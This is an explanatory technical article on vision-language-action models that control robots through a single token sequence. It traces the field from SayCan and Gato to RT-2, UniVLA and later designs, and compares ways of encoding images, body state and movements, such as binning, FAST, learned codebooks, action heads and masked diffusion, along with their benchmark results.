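# Embodied AI models that put vision, language and action in one token sequence

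## What a single token stream is and what it replaced

Embodied AI acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled robot or a video game character. The software has to turn a camera image and an instruction, and often joint readings, into movement. Since 2022, a growing number of research groups have done this with one neural network that reads these inputs as a single sequence and continues it with words, images or movements. A model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot or game actions is usually called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build most VLAs from vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models trained further to take images as well as text.

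In one earlier design, a language model controlled a robot by picking a skill from a fixed list, and separate software carried the skill out. Many of the benefits people claim for the newer design concern what that list left out.

### Tokens, embeddings and the next-token rule

A token is one unit in the sequence that a model reads or writes. In text it is usually a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) started from a language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Each token has a number, which is only a label. The model uses it to look up a row in a large table. The row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. Training adjusts the table together with the rest of the network, so tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors.

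Pictures have no vocabulary, but they can join the sequence as vectors. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) cut each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and put them in reading order. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is 768 numbers. A small network turns these into one vector as long as a word's embedding (2,048 numbers in their model) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 64 such vectors. The rest of the network then processes patches and words in the same way.

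The network that does the handling is a transformer. Each of its layers updates the vector at every position by mixing in vectors from earlier positions, and it computes the proportions of the mixture from the vectors themselves. In this way the vector for "can" in an instruction can take up information from the patches that show a can. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the sequence yields a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this entry comes next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. For a sequence of three tokens the model's probability is

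p(w1, w2, w3) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × p(w3 | w1, w2),

and longer sequences only add factors. Training raises the probability of the tokens that did in fact come next in the training data.

In the formula, w does not have to be a word. If some tokens stand for movements, and the training data include recordings of people steering a robot, the same procedure produces a model that takes a picture and an instruction and predicts the movement a human operator would probably have made. Roboticists had long trained controllers to copy demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. Next-token training on robot recordings is behavioural cloning in a different format.

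### A language model with a list of skills

The clearest example of the older arrangement is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). They built it at Google for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen and proposed 551 skills in seven families, such as picking up objects, opening drawers and driving to a counter. Each skill had a short description in words ("pick up the sponge"), a learned controller that performed it, and a value function that estimated from the robot's current observation how likely the skill was to succeed.

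Suppose a user tells the robot about a spilled drink and asks for help. The language model does not compose a reply. It computes, for each skill on the list, how probable that skill's description is as the next step after the request. The system then multiplies this by the value function's estimate:

chance that the skill advances the task ∝ p(description | instruction) × p(success | current scene).

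The system runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill's description to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest product. For the spill, the sequence was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and had three people rate each attempt. The plan was right in 84% of cases and the robot carried out the task in 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The division of labour made sense at the time, because when the group fed the full instruction straight to a learned controller, with no language model to break it up, the robot completed none of the 101 tasks.

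SayCan had interface restrictions on both input and output, meaning limits on the form of what the agent could be told and what it could output. Its language model received only text, and camera images influenced the decision only through one number per skill, a value function's estimate of the skill's chance of success. A user could not give the system a photograph of the arrangement they wanted, and the language model lacked the visual information it needed for requests such as picking up whichever bag was about to fall off the table. In *RT-2*, Chebotar and Yu (2023) made this their main criticism of planners like SayCan. The restriction also hid failures. If a skill went wrong while its value function still gave a high chance of success, the system could not easily react.

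However a request was phrased, the system could only turn it into a series of listed skills. A user could not ask for a grip by the handle or a slower approach unless someone had trained that as a skill, and in its basic form the system could not ask the user a question. Ahn and colleagues regarded the range and quality of the skills as the system's main bottleneck. In one trial, they added drawer skills and gave the system 21 requests that involved drawers. It planned all of them correctly but carried out only 33%, so a better language model would not have helped in that trial. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) also objected in *RT-2* that the controllers under such a planner gain nothing from the language model's web-scale knowledge.

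The menu of skills did have advantages. A person could read each choice in plain words, along with the scores of the alternatives, and the robot could attempt only skills someone had trained and named in advance.

### Gato and PaLM-E

Reed and colleagues, at DeepMind, dropped the menu. Their model, Gato, had one set of 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real arm, captioning images and holding conversations. They wrote everything as one flat sequence. For a control task, each time step consisted of observation tokens, a separator and then action tokens. The training objective counted only text and actions, so Gato never learned to predict images. To run it, the group usually began the sequence with a recorded demonstration of the task, then added the current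 observation. Gato produced an action one token at a time, and the group converted the tokens into a button press or an arm command.

On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored over half as high as that task's expert. That is respectable for a model kept small enough to control a robot in real time, with a context of just 1,024 tokens. It is much less clear that learning some tasks helped it with others. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for embodied agents, but said the results did not yet show the full benefit of a shared framework. According to *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), Gato had effectively learned only one task on real hardware, stacking coloured blocks.

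PaLM-E started from an already trained language model, Google's PaLM, whereas Reed and colleagues had trained a new network from scratch. Driess and colleagues inserted vectors for images and robot state among the word vectors, at any place in a sentence. A user could ask what had happened between two pictures, with each picture placed where a noun would go. The largest version had 562 billion parameters.

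PaLM-E provided evidence that training on some tasks can improve performance on others. In a simulated domain where a robot grasps and stacks objects, a version trained only on that domain, with 320 examples for each of two planning tasks, succeeded 31% and 33% of the time. The same design reached 74% and 75% when its training also included web images and data from other robots. These scores measure whether the model chose the right steps, and PaLM-E did not move anything itself. It removed SayCan's restriction on input but kept most of the restriction on output, since it wrote text that, on robot tasks, had to name skills from a small set that other controllers could perform. On a real tabletop, it issued a short instruction about once a second, and a smaller model turned each one into arm movements at five per second.

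### RT-2 as a worked example

In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) describes the next step as deleting the smaller model. Brohan and colleagues took two existing VLMs, PaLI-X (5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion), and trained them to output the robot's movements directly. They called the result RT-2 and introduced the term vision-language-action model for the category.

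The prompt is the current camera image and a question of the form "what action should the robot take to [task]". The answer is a string of numbers. Chebotar and Yu give the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".

| Numbers | What they set |
|---|---|
| 1 | a flag: continue the task or end it |
| 128, 91, 241 | change in the gripper's position along x, y and z |
| 5, 101, 127 | change in the gripper's rotation about x, y and z |
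| 217 | how far the gripper extends |

Accounts differ on whether the position and rotation values are places to go to or amounts to move by. Lee reads them as coordinates, but Brohan and colleagues define them as changes from where the gripper is now and write each of the six with a Δ. Their sample string adds to the confusion because it has seven numbers instead of the eight they describe. The other strings they print support their definition, since most of the values are close to 128, the middle of the scale, as one would expect if the middle means roughly no movement.

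The scale has 256 steps because the group divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. If the range for position were, say, 5 centimetres either way, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide, and the string above would mean almost no movement along x, about 1.4 centimetres backwards along y and about 4.4 centimetres forwards along z. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the group used those. In PaLM-E, it overwrote the 256 tokens that occurred least often in text. There are several ways to encode a movement, and this one was attractive in 2023 because the VLM needed no new parts.

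After each string, the robot makes the corresponding small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives the same question again. A task such as moving a can across a counter may take dozens of rounds.

During robot tasks, the software still restricts RT-2 to valid action tokens, so that it cannot answer a request for movement with a sentence. But the model can choose any combination of values for the command, and seven quantities with 256 values each allow about 7 × 10^16 different commands. This figure is not strictly comparable with SayCan's 551 skills, since a command covers a fraction of a second and a skill covers a whole action, but it gives an idea of how much less the designers had fixed in advance.

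Brohan and colleagues had collected the robot data for RT-1, a much smaller model with 35 million parameters. Over 17 months, they used 13 robots to gather about 130,000 human demonstrations of more than 700 instructions in kitchen settings. For RT-2, the group mixed these demonstrations with the VLMs' original web data, so that robot recordings made up about half of the training mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They did this to keep the model from losing what it had learned earlier. Hancock, in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*, describes that loss as the central difficulty of the approach, because learning to act often erases the understanding that made the VLM worth using.

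On tasks like those in the demonstrations, RT-2's two main versions succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, about the same as RT-1's 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions averaged 62% and RT-1 averaged 32%. Another test used commands that depend on knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 60% of these trials, the PaLM-E version in 40% and RT-1 in 17%.

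It is hard to tell from these numbers how much of this came from the single stream, because RT-2 differed from RT-1 in size and pretraining as well as format. A 5-billion-parameter version that the group trained from scratch scored only 9% on the unfamiliar scenes, which suggests that the VLM pretraining mattered a great deal. Mixing in web data helped less evenly than the group's summary implies. It raised the average from 52% to 63% in the large model but only from 42% to 44% in the small one, where performance on the harder backgrounds fell. The PaLM-E result is slightly compromised because, as Brohan and colleagues disclose in a footnote, that model's earlier training had included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without the movements.

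The web data did not teach RT-2 new movements. RT-2 could apply a familiar pick or push to objects that were not in its demonstrations, but it could not wipe with a towel, fold one, or reliably grasp an object by its handle. In one trial it pushed a pen correctly towards its target, but the pen rolled off the table.

It was also slow. The 55-billion-parameter version was too large to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second over the network. The 5-billion-parameter version reached about five. That is fast enough to move a can but too slow for most work that needs quick corrections.

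These results are all from 2023, and speed in particular has changed since. In late 2024 Physical Intelligence, a start-up that former Google roboticists helped to found, announced π0, a model that produces up to 50 movements per second. Lee considers RT-2's basic architecture the ancestor of most of the models that now control commercial robots, but general-purpose models have begun to compete with them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that one such model, GPT-6 Astra, specifies gripper positions directly but pauses for seconds between movements.

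### Three degrees of unification

People use phrases like "one model for everything" for designs that share quite different amounts. Three degrees are worth keeping apart.

Some models put only their inputs in one sequence. PaLM-E, for example, takes images, body state and instructions together, but it outputs text, and a separate controller produces the movement.

Gato and RT-2 include actions in their output vocabulary, so the same weights produce both words and movements as tokens. This allows a sentence to come directly before a movement in the same output. Brohan and colleagues tried this with a variant of RT-2 that wrote a short plan before its action numbers. When they asked it for something to hammer a nail with, it picked up a rock. Models for games and computer screens have also followed Gato's approach. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several, including the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA),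 which encodes the actions of many bodies as tokens. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that GEA reached 83% on a simulated task of fetching objects in unfamiliar homes, better than a specialist controller that had access to the simulator's true state.

Some models, such as π0, combine a shared backbone with a separate action head. The backbone, a large pretrained transformer, still processes the whole input, but the action head, a smaller network, converts the backbone's internal vectors into continuous movements without using tokens from the vocabulary.

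Researchers disagree about whether this last design belongs with the others. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, a survey of submissions to a large machine-learning conference, treats the definition of a VLA as unsettled. Brohan and colleagues considered it critical to RT-2 that language and action shared all their weights, "without introducing action-only model layer components". An action head is such a component, so by that standard a model that has one does not write its movements into a single token stream. A common, looser definition of a VLA requires that the model take images and language and generate control commands directly, which excludes systems that merely select from ready-made skills. A model with an action head meets this definition.

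The two sides contrast unified models with different things. People whose main concern is the skill menu count a model with a separate action head as unified, because the backbone can pass the head far more than the name of a skill, and users can still give instructions in any form the backbone accepts. The stricter definition matters more for claims about the output, such as the claim that a robot's stated plan and its movement come from the same computation. With a separate head, the design no longer guarantees this, so it has to be tested.

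## Turning images, body state and movements into tokens

Developers can represent a model's inputs and movements as tokens, which are symbols from a finite list, or as continuous numbers. If images, body state and movements are all tokens, the model can generate any of them as it generates words, by predicting the next token. However, converting them to tokens loses some detail and often makes the sequence very long. Vectors of continuous numbers keep the detail, but the model needs extra parts to output them.

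### Images as patches or as codes

Most VLAs read images as continuous vectors, much as Gato did. *HybridVLA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes each picture through two pretrained image networks, joins the two results for each patch into 2,176 numbers, and uses a small layer to convert these into a vector as long as a word's embedding. Two patches that differ slightly in colour get slightly different vectors. Outputting images is difficult with this approach because next-token training needs a list of candidates over which the model can spread its probability, and no such list exists for patch vectors. Such a model can describe a picture in words, but it cannot continue the sequence with a new picture unless its developers attach a separate image generator.

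A learned codebook gives images a fixed list of possible tokens. In the standard version, developers train an encoder network that shrinks a picture to a small grid of vectors, a table of perhaps several thousand vectors (the codebook), and a decoder network that turns a grid back into a picture. The software replaces each vector in the encoder's grid with the nearest one in the table. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the difference between the decoded picture and the original. The row numbers of the chosen vectors serve as the picture's tokens. A language model can predict these tokens as it predicts words, and the decoder turns the predictions into an image.

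How much detail survives depends mainly on the size of the grid. Syed, Mercat and colleagues (2026) turn a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 16 by 16 tokens in *SUAVE*, so each token stands for an area with 768 colour values. With a codebook of 8,192 entries, for instance, a token carries 13 bits of information, while the original values take up 6,144 bits. Small details are lost first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar tokenizer in *MMaDA-VLA* and found that the images their model predicts blur the gripper and small objects, which they attribute to the low number of tokens. Losing these details matters when a robot has to grasp something like a handle. A finer grid keeps more of them but makes the sequence longer.

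### UniVLA

In *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used codes for everything. Their model, UniVLA, is unrelated to another robot model of the same name from that year. UniVLA has 8.5 billion parameters and starts from Emu3, which already handled images as codes. The image tokenizer shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight, so a picture of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 25 × 25 = 625 tokens. A compression scheme called FAST, described below, turns movements into tokens. The 1,024 action tokens replace the last entries of the text vocabulary. Four more tokens mark the beginning and end of each image and each run of movements.

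For a robot task the sequence is

instruction, image 1, movements 1, image 2, movements 2, …

with the instruction only at the beginning. Training has two stages. In the first, the group used 622,000 robot videos without any movement data. The model read an instruction and the opening frame and predicted the later frames, and only image tokens counted towards the training loss. In the second stage, the group put the movements back into the sequence and counted only action tokens. When UniVLA controls a robot it reads images but writes only movements, so it does not spend time generating pictures.

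The group tested UniVLA mainly on three simulated benchmarks common in this literature. LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks for a robot arm, with 50 demonstrations per task. In CALVIN, the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and its score is the number it finishes before it fails, so the best possible score is 5. SimplerEnv imitates real robot set-ups to test models trained on real recordings. UniVLA succeeded in 95.5% of LIBERO trials. On CALVIN, it averaged 4.41 tasks in a room absent from its training data, against 4.28 for the best earlier model in the comparison. On SimplerEnv, it raised the best score from 42.7% to 69.8%.

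The ablations, in which the group removed or replaced parts of the training, are more informative than these totals. The models in the rows below all had the same second stage and differ only in what came before it.

| First training stage | LIBERO | SimplerEnv | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0% | 1.46 |
| Predict movements | 43.9% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Predict single images from text | 69.8% | 6.3% | 3.79 |
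| Predict video without instructions | 78.9% | 17.7% | 3.59 |
| Predict video from instructions | 94.2% | 64.6% | 4.61 |

Training the model to predict movements made it perform worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to differences between the robots' action formats. Training it to predict images improved its performance greatly. The video stage also made the model less dependent on demonstrations. With a tenth of the CALVIN data, it averaged 3.19 tasks with the video stage and 0.15 without it.

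Part of the jump from 48.5% to 94.2% came from repairing a weak starting point, so it doesn't measure the benefit of a shared vocabulary over other designs. A score of 48.5% is poor for LIBERO, and OpenVLA, an open-source model with continuous image input, reached 76.5% in the same comparison. When the group skipped the video stage but made the model predict images during the second stage, LIBERO success was still 88.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from predicting images, which only a model with image codes can do without additional parts.

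The comparison with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens, also overstates UniVLA's advantage. Wang and colleagues give π0-FAST's LIBERO score as 85.5%. In *FASTer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list that figure for a version that encodes each movement relative to the arm's position at the start of the chunk, and 94.2% for a version that encodes the change from one step to the next. UniVLA also encodes step-to-step changes, so the fairer comparison is with the second version, which scores about one percentage point lower than UniVLA overall and about seven points lower on LIBERO's long tasks.

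Syed and colleagues later measured UniVLA at 66.7% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, wording and other features of the LIBERO tasks. π0.5, a successor to π0 that reads images as continuous vectors, scored 84.7% in the same tests. But the two models differ in so many other ways that this gap alone is weak evidence about image encoding.

### Body state

A robot's proprioception, its reading of its own joint positions and gripper state, is a short list of numbers. FASTer rounds the numbers to integers and writes them as text, and MMaDA-VLA appends them to the instruction. This requires no new parts in the model. Seven three-digit numbers might take 28 text tokens, counting a separator after each, but the model reads them all in one pass, so the delay is negligible.

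The alternative is a small network that projects the whole list into one vector. This avoids rounding, but the backbone was not previously trained on such vectors and has to learn to interpret them. HybridVLA compares both methods in a single test on ten simulated tasks. Using the vector raised success modestly, from 67% to 72% for movements from the model's continuous output and from 59% to 65% for movements from its tokens.

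Projection becomes more attractive as bodies get more complicated. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a state of 148 numbers, with room for two arms and the finger joints of two hands, and a second list that marks which entries a given robot has. As text, the state alone could take nearly 600 tokens. Physical Intelligence also moved from text to a projected vector with its π0.7 model.

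### Bins, digits and the token budget

RT-2 uses the simplest encoding of movements, dividing each dimension into 256 bins. If the bins are 0.4 millimetres wide, decoding a token to the centre of its bin introduces an error of at most 0.2 millimetres. Liu and colleagues say in the FASTer paper that errors noticeably harm a robot's work at around a centimetre, so 256 bins are precise enough by that standard.

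If a developer sets the binning range by the largest value in the data, one faulty recording can widen every bin. Syed and colleagues instead set the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile and clip whatever lies outside, so the robot cannot reproduce the most extreme 2% of demonstrated values in each dimension. Binning also discards the order of the values. If the correct bin is 128, the training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to 128, so a guess of 129 is penalized as much as a guess of 5.

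The more serious difficulty is the number of tokens. An arm with seven dimensions that receives 50 commands a second needs 7 × 50 = 350 tokens for one second of movement, and two arms need 700. A model that generates tokens from left to right has to run once for each token. Liu and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per run on a recent graphics card, the RTX 5090, using a small network that only generates action tokens. At that speed, one second of movement takes 2.2 seconds to generate for one arm and 4.5 seconds for two. The same group reports a delay of about three seconds for 150 to 200 tokens with the FAST tokenizer, or 15 to 20 milliseconds per token. At that rate, one second of movement would take 5 to 7 seconds for one arm and 10 to 14 seconds for two.

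A robot in this position has to stand still most of the time or act on old images. To keep up, the model must generate each second of movement in a second or less. Processing the images and instruction took 88 milliseconds in the FASTer tests, which leaves time for about 140 tokens at the faster rate.

At low control rates, bins fit within that budget and work reasonably well. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) used them on LIBERO at 10 commands a second, where a one-second chunk is 70 tokens, and the robot succeeded in 89.5% of trials. The FASTer paper reports only 54.1% for what appears to be the same encoding. Both groups built on versions of PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, so the gap is a reason not to compare tokenizers across papers.

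Movements can also be written as ordinary text. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites VLM2VLA, which expresses commands in the VLM's existing natural-language vocabulary. This keeps the backbone's output close to what it was pretrained to produce. PaLI-X had a single token for each number RT-2 needed, but many vocabularies split numbers into digits. If "128" and the space after it take four tokens, one second of movement for one arm grows to 1,400 tokens, which take about 9 seconds to generate at 6.4 milliseconds each. Plain text therefore makes most sense when the model only issues an occasional target position and other software works out the path.

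### Compressing movements with FAST

Successive commands in a smooth movement are nearly the same, so most of the 350 tokens carry little information. FAST, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025, removes much of the repetition in two steps.

It begins with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress pictures. The transform describes a run of N values x as a sum of cosine waves, from a flat line (k = 0) to rapid wiggles:

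c(k) = s(k) × Σ x(n) × cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2N), summed over n = 0 to N − 1,

where s(0) = √(1/N) and s(k) = √(2/N) for all other k.

Suppose an arm's command along x takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The four coefficients are 0.5, −0.223, 0 and −0.016. FAST multiplies them by a constant and rounds, so a multiplier of 10 gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the calculation gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. If the scale covers 5 centimetres in each direction, the largest error is about 1 millimetre. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but leave fewer zeros.

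Now add a gripper command that stays at 1.0. Its coefficients after rounding are 20, 0, 0, 0. FAST puts the flat-line coefficients of all dimensions first and the faster waves after them:

5, 20, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The other step is byte-pair encoding, a standard method for building text vocabularies. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of sequences, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Here it would probably soon merge "0 0" into token A, then "A A" into token B. The sequence would then become 5, 20, −2, B, 0, which is five tokens for eight numbers. Longer chunks usually save more because they contain longer runs of zeros.

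The reduction in tokens is large but not enough for complicated robots. In the FASTer tests, each prediction for a robot with 21 controlled dimensions covered 32 steps, which would take 672 tokens with bins. Liu and colleagues give 150 to 200 FAST tokens for two seconds of such whole-body movement, and π0-FAST still took 1.1 to 3 seconds to produce a chunk. The time varies because a jerky movement has more non-zero coefficients than a smooth one and so needs more tokens. Because the length varies, the model can also produce a sequence that does not decode into a complete chunk. Shirai and colleagues discard such outputs and run the model again, which they say is rarely necessary.

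A poor vocabulary lowers the success rate. In the TOAST tests, the public FAST vocabulary, which covers many kinds of robot, gave 85.7% success on LIBERO, while a vocabulary rebuilt from recordings of a similar single arm gave 92.4%. With only a sixteenth of the demonstrations, the public vocabulary gave 17.8% and the rebuilt one 34.4%.

### Learned codebooks

FAST describes every movement with the same fixed set of waves. The building blocks in a learned codebook come from robot recordings, much as those in an image codebook come from pictures.

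The tokenizer in FASTer first groups related quantities, keeping position, rotation and gripper state separate. An encoder turns the groups into vectors, which the tokenizer then approximates using several codebooks in succession. The first codebook supplies the nearest available vector, and each later one encodes the remaining error. If the vectors were single numbers, 0.37 might become 0.25 from a coarse table, plus 0.10 from a finer one, plus 0.02 from the finest. Liu and colleagues use three codebooks of 4,096 entries. Twenty steps of seven-dimensional arm movement, or 140 numbers, always become 21 tokens.

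The group also made the model predict seven tokens in one pass, since tokens from the same codebook depend only weakly on one another. The whole chunk takes three passes. The times below are for an RTX 5090 and include processing the images. I calculated two of them from the group's measurements.

| Encoding of 20 steps for one arm | Passes for the movement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bins, one token at a time | 140 | about 980 ms (calculated) |
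| FAST tokens (π0-FAST) | varies | 197–556 ms |
| FASTer tokens, one at a time | 21 | about 225 ms (calculated) |
| FASTer tokens, seven at a time | 3 | 112 ms |
| Continuous action head (π0) | a few refinement steps | 176 ms |

At the same compression ratio, a second of movement at 50 commands a second would need about 53 tokens instead of 350. Generating them one at a time would take a third of a second instead of 2.2 seconds.

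Predicting in blocks did not lower FASTer's success rate on LIBERO, which was 97.9% with blocks and 95.4% without. On the SimplerEnv tasks, FASTer reached 87.9%, compared with 76.5% for π0-FAST. The best codebook had 4,096 entries. With 8,192, some entries went unused and success fell to 96.3%. However, 1,024 entries did worse than 512 (93.2% against 95.4%), so differences of a couple of points in these results may well be noise.

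A learned codebook can fail completely on unfamiliar movements. Shirai and colleagues trained one with an earlier method, VQ-VLA, using only real-robot recordings. It reconstructed LIBERO's movements badly, and the policy that used it succeeded in 0% of trials. Better policy training cannot fix this, because even the correct tokens decode to the wrong movement. The FASTer group reports that its tokenizer transfers well to robots outside its training data, and that transfer improves with more data.

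Small tokenizer errors can also reverse the adjustment a robot makes for an object's position, and average accuracy hides this. If the cup is in a different place in two demonstrations, the gripper might need to stop 4 millimetres further to the right in the second than in the first. If the tokenizer shifts the first stop 3 millimetres to the right and the second 3 millimetres to the left, the second stop ends up 2 millimetres to the left of the first, even though each movement is nearly correct.

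To measure this problem, Lian and colleagues took each chunk's 32 nearest neighbours, ranked them by physical distance before and after tokenization, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Across 55 evaluations, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with policy success, compared with 0.54 for reconstruction accuracy. Their tokenizer, ActionPiece, adds two training penalties that push similar movements towards similar codes and dissimilar movements towards different ones. They compared six tokenizers using the same backbone (Qwen3-VL-4B), training data and settings.

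| Tokenizer | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ActionPiece | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| ActionCodec | 93.7% | 64.2% |
| FAST | 92.1% | 64.3% |
| FASTer's tokenizer | 91.3% | 62.6% |
| Standard successive codebooks | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| OAT | 86.1% | 60.7% |

The comparison is unusually well controlled, and the two penalties account for the whole rise from the standard codebooks to ActionPiece. I would not rely much on the order of the tokenizers in the middle. FASTer's tokenizer ranks below FAST here but above it in FASTer's own tests. Lian and colleagues had to rebuild FASTer's tokenizer from the published description and used ordinary one-at-a-time prediction for every tokenizer. Each group found its own method best by a few points.

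### Several token sequences for one movement

With byte-pair encoding, different token sequences can decode to exactly the same movement, which can be useful. The five zeros in the FAST example could be "B, 0", "A, A, 0" or "0, B". But FAST always produces the same split, and training penalises the model for predicting any other. With few demonstrations, the model may partly memorise the splits instead of learning the movements.

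In TOAST, Shirai and colleagues draw a different split each time a demonstration comes up in training. A vocabulary built with a related method gives every token a probability. The software finds the 64 most probable splits and picks one with

chance of a split ∝ (product of its tokens' probabilities)^α.

A small α makes the choice among splits more even, and a large α nearly always selects the most probable one. The group used α = 0.1 in simulation. Nothing changes when the model controls the robot, and the method adds negligible training time.

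Sampling the splits helps more when data is scarce. With all of LIBERO's demonstrations, TOAST reached 91.4% and a version with fixed splits reached 90.9%. With a sixteenth of them, the scores were 42.8% and 36.0%. On four tasks with a real arm, with 60 to 200 demonstrations per task, success was 50.8% with sampling and 35.0% without. These tasks also differed from the simulated ones in other ways, so scarce data may not explain the entire gap. Generating one second of movement for the real arm (20 commands) took 168 milliseconds. Sampling does not carry over directly to learned codebooks, which give each movement only one sequence.

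### Continuous action heads

Developers usually train action heads, such as the one in π0, by flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a movement. Training takes a demonstrated chunk and mixes it with noise:

mixture = (1 − τ) × movement + τ × noise.

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 1 and the clean movement at τ = 0. The head receives the mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's vectors for the images and instruction. In CogACT2, the head outputs the clean movement. Some other models output the direction from noise to movement, which gives the same information.

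To produce a movement, the software starts with noise and moves it towards the head's estimate in small steps. Suppose one command should be 0.4 and the noise is −0.8. If the head estimates 0.4 every time, four equal steps give −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. In practice, the estimate changes as the mixture becomes less noisy. If some demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that outputs a single best guess may average the two routes and hit the obstacle. Flow matching can avoid this because different starting noise can lead to either route.

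The head refines all the numbers in a chunk together, so its running time hardly depends on how many there are. In the FASTer tests, π0 took 176 milliseconds for one arm and 225 for the 21-dimensional robot, while π0-FAST took at most 556 milliseconds for the arm and up to 3 seconds for the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts π0 at around 10 runs a second and OpenVLA, which outputs binned tokens, at 5. Each run of π0 produces a whole chunk, so it can supply up to 50 movements a second.

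It is less clear that heads produce better movements. π0 and the better version of π0-FAST share a backbone, and Liu and colleagues list both at 94.2% on LIBERO. On SimplerEnv tasks, the version with tokens scored higher, 76.5% to 66.7%. CogACT2 does show that a simple head can perform well. It has 2.4 billion parameters, its head reads every vector in the backbone's last layer, and Liang and colleagues report that it scores 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus. But it also trained on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, so its lead over ActionPiece, which scored 68.8%, doesn't show that heads work better than tokens.

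A new head lacks the backbone's web-scale pretraining, and its early training signals can damage the backbone unless developers block them.

HybridVLA gets both kinds of output from one network. The language model itself performs the refinement steps, using diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and then outputs the same movement again as binned tokens. The tokens come second because the training sequence contains the correct action tokens, and the continuous part could copy the answer if they came first. With the tokens first, success with the continuous output was 65% instead of 72%. When the robot runs, the software averages the two movements if the model's confidence in its tokens is above a threshold, and otherwise uses only the continuous one. Liu and colleagues report gains of 17% in simulation and 19% on real robots over earlier models. They also find that the continuous output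 is better for precise work and moving objects, while tokens are better for flexible instructions and unfamiliar objects.

### Filling in all positions in parallel

Masked diffusion also represents everything as tokens but doesn't generate them from left to right. During training, the software replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore them from the tokens that remain. To generate a movement, the software first masks every output position. The model predicts all of them at once, the software keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the others again, and the cycle repeats. Unlike in left-to-right generation, the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

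This makes it practical to generate an image along with the movement. MMaDA-VLA, which has 8 billion parameters, fills in an image of the scene at the end of the chunk together with the movements that lead there, which it represents with 256 bins. It reached 98.0% on LIBERO and 4.78 on CALVIN in the unfamiliar room, ahead of UniVLA's 95.5% and 4.41. Without pretraining on 53 million robot samples, it scored 94.5% and 4.56.

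In smaller experiments without that pretraining, removing the predicted image lowered the CALVIN score from 4.56 to 4.08. Completing the image before predicting movements gave 4.38. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in a finished image carry over into the movements, whereas parallel refinement lets the model revise both. These results agree with UniVLA's finding that predicting images helps the model act.

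More passes take longer, but with too few, the tokens may not fit together, because the model's prediction of one token cannot depend on the others it predicts in the same pass. MMaDA-VLA did best with 24 passes. On an A100 graphics card, a chunk took 2.0 seconds, or 1.4 seconds with intermediate results stored and reused. Such a delay matters on a real robot, but LIBERO and CALVIN scores do not reflect it if the simulation waits for the model.

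SUAVE uses four passes. Its two predicted images, one for each camera, together contain 512 tokens. Generating these one at a time would take 3.3 seconds, even at 6.4 milliseconds per token. SUAVE produces both images and five movements, which cover one second, in 1.03 seconds. Syed and colleagues report about 2.5 movements a second on a real arm, as expected if the robot alternates between one second of moving and one second of waiting.

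What SUAVE does depends on which tokens are masked. If only the future images are masked, it predicts how the scene will look a second later, based on the camera images so far and the instruction. If only the movements are masked, it acts as an ordinary robot policy. Videos of people contain no robot movements, but they can still be used for training if the movement positions are masked and left out of the loss. On a real robot arm, pretraining on robot recordings raised the average task score from 0.31 to 0.67 out of 1. Adding human video raised it to 0.69, a difference indistinguishable from chance.

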